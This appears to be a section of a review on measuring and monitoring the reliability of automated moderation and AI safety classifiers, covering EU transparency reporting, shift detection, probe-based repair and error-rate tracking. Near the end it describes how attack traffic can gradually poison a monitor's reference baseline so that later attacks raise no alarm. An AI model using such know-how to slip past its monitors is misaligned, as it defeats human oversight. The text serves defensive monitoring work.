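The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides reporting templates with a section for these figures. Agarwal and colleagues explain that platforms must give accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, and describe how they calculated them. Platforms had to start collecting data for the templates in July 2025, and the first reports were due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*.

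The rules do not define accuracy. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, users appeal 157,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 47,000. It could report an error rate of 4.7% (the share of removals it reversed) or 30% (the share of appeals that succeeded). Reviewers who checked a random sample of removals might find a third rate, such as 8%, because many people whose posts were wrongly removed never appeal.

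Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could improve an appeals-based figure by granting fewer appeals. They also cite Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, whose 2026 study of Instagram's reporting documented labels such as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate" for measures that are not equivalent.

A platform cannot calculate recall from removed posts alone, because it also needs to know how many violations it left up. The passage Agarwal and colleagues quote from the rules requires a description of the method but does not mention whether the platform also used the labelled posts to tune the classifier or its threshold. If a report omits this, readers cannot tell how much its figures overstate performance.

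Appeals and user reports can still show that a published figure overstates a monitor's reliability. In the example, the platform reversed 47,000 removals. If it had promised at least 97% precision, it could have made at most 30,000 wrongful removals. It therefore missed that target unless more than 36% of the reversals had another cause, such as goodwill or new evidence. This holds regardless of who chose to appeal, because further appeals could only reveal more errors.

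User reports put an upper bound on the detection rate in the same way. If automated systems remove 1,000,000 posts and the platform later removes another 140,000 because users reported them, the automated systems caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 violations, or 88%. This bound holds even if few users report violations, provided that the 1,000,000 includes every violating post that any automated system removed and the other 140,000 were real violations that those systems missed.

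Neither calculation can show that a monitor works well, since few appeals or reports may just mean that few people complained. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory but have not tested it on platform data. They also note that the EU rules do not require platforms to set a target in advance, so there is often no target to check results against.

The records are large enough for such checks. The Commission has reported that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. Those totals combine many platforms and types of content, so they cannot show how accurate any one monitor is.

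### Detecting changes without labels

A team that cannot label live traffic can still check whether its classifier's scores have changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that stores an early sample of scores as a fixed reference and compares it with the latest 100 or 200. The monitor uses the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. If 10% of reference scores and 40% of recent scores are above 0.5, for example, the statistic is at least 0.3. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams of benign prompts.

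The experiment used four safety classifiers and five kinds of traffic change, including paraphrased harmful prompts and public jailbreaks. All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm. In 87% of them, the alarm came after the change began and a matching benign stream raised no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, those alarms came an average of 40 items after the change began. However, the new traffic was mostly harmful and the reference traffic was benign, so the test measured how quickly the monitor detected a large increase in harmful prompts, not whether it could detect a drop in a classifier's accuracy.

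One classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when it received harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing. Setting the threshold on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. Thresholds set on curated prompts caused a similar problem in the Dolly experiment in the previous section.

After an alarm, Leong's system is meant to adapt without new labels. It uses conformal sets of possible labels, like those described earlier for graphs, with a 90% coverage target, and abstains when a set contains both labels or neither. To adjust these sets, it trains a second classifier to distinguish old traffic from new, then gives more weight to older labelled examples that resemble the new traffic.

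This adjustment failed for three of the four safety classifiers. The second classifier separated old traffic from new so completely that every old example received the minimum weight. Reducing the safety classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions raised the share of sets containing the true label on public jailbreaks from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. But a set with both labels always contains the true one and leaves the case undecided. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, so these gains may have come with many more undecided cases.

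### Using labels to repair a classifier

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) presents a method for estimating when a safety classifier's verdict is wrong. The method needs access to the classifier's internal activations and examples labelled under the platform's own policy. It trains one small probe on items the classifier called safe and another on items it called unsafe. The system reverses a verdict if a probe estimates that it is more likely wrong than right.

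The researchers tested three classifiers on two datasets, using a language model to apply the policy. Agreement with that model rose in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, with the largest increase from 79% to 92%. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers had missed. The false-positive rate also rose in three combinations, in one case from 1.8% to 8.8%. Agreement with human labels improved in only four of the six, so part of the gain may reflect the language model's own judgement.

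The probes also monitor live traffic without labels. A CUSUM test keeps a running total that rises when more verdicts than usual look doubtful and falls otherwise, and it raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The test detected all 100 simulated attacks on one classifier, each of which gradually added items from an unfamiliar category of harm. The typical attack made up 11.5% of traffic when the test raised the alarm. On clean traffic, the test raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores also detected every attack, slightly later but with no false alarms.

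After an alarm, the team runs an audit. It labels 300 new items, retrains the probes on them and tests the probes on another 300 labelled items. It accepts the update if the detection and false-positive rates are no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the attack. Otherwise it repeats the process, for up to four attempts in total. This worked in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels.

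Passing this check is weak evidence that a repair helped. Detection rates measured on 300 items had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the permitted drop. Repeated attempts also give more chances to pass by luck. Detection improved in only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs, and the median change across all 79 was 1.4 points.

### Tracking the error rate with a few labels

A team that labels a small random sample of every batch can track the error rate directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many labels from another model. The true labels show how far the other model's labels overstate or understate the error rate, and the method adjusts its estimate by that amount, as in the earlier correction of a judge's totals.

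The test compares a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment with an upper limit on the original error rate plus a tolerance. The team can check the results after every batch without raising the chance of a false alarm above a chosen maximum. This guarantee does not depend on the quality of the other model's labels, but it requires the true labels to come from random samples of current traffic. Labels from flagged items alone would not be enough.

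In one experiment, a language model answering questions began receiving harder ones after batch 200. Each batch had one item with a true label and 15 without. The average error rate passed the permitted level at batch 280, and the method raised an alarm at about batch 500, compared with 530 when it used only the true labels. In an image test, it raised an alarm at batch 760, compared with 800 when it used only the true labels. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm in that test. The researchers did not test the method on content moderation.

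An error rate averaged since deployment can hide a recent rise. Suppose a monitor's error rate is 5% for 900 batches, then 15%. If the team permits an increase of 2 points, the average does not pass 7% until 225 batches after the rise, and sampling error delays the alarm further. Rare harm adds to the delay because if one item in a thousand is harmful and the team labels one random item per batch, it will label a harmful item only about once every thousand batches.

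### When people can influence the threshold

Anyone who can send traffic to a monitor can influence any threshold set from that traffic. If a platform keeps updating its baseline for normal traffic, repeated abuse can become part of that baseline.

Sandoval and Topcu saw this when they ran simulated attacks in sequence. After each successful repair, they added the latest attack to the reference traffic for future alarms. In two of five sequences, a later attack raised no alarm, so there was no audit to show what the classifier had missed. In the longest sequence, attacks eventually made up more than half of the reference traffic.

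A fixed reference sample limits this influence because new traffic cannot change it. But the sample becomes outdated as ordinary users change what they write, which leads to more false alarms. For long deployments, Leong recommends updating the sample with recent traffic. A platform can make these updates less risky by having people label a random selection of the new traffic and adding only the items they judge benign.
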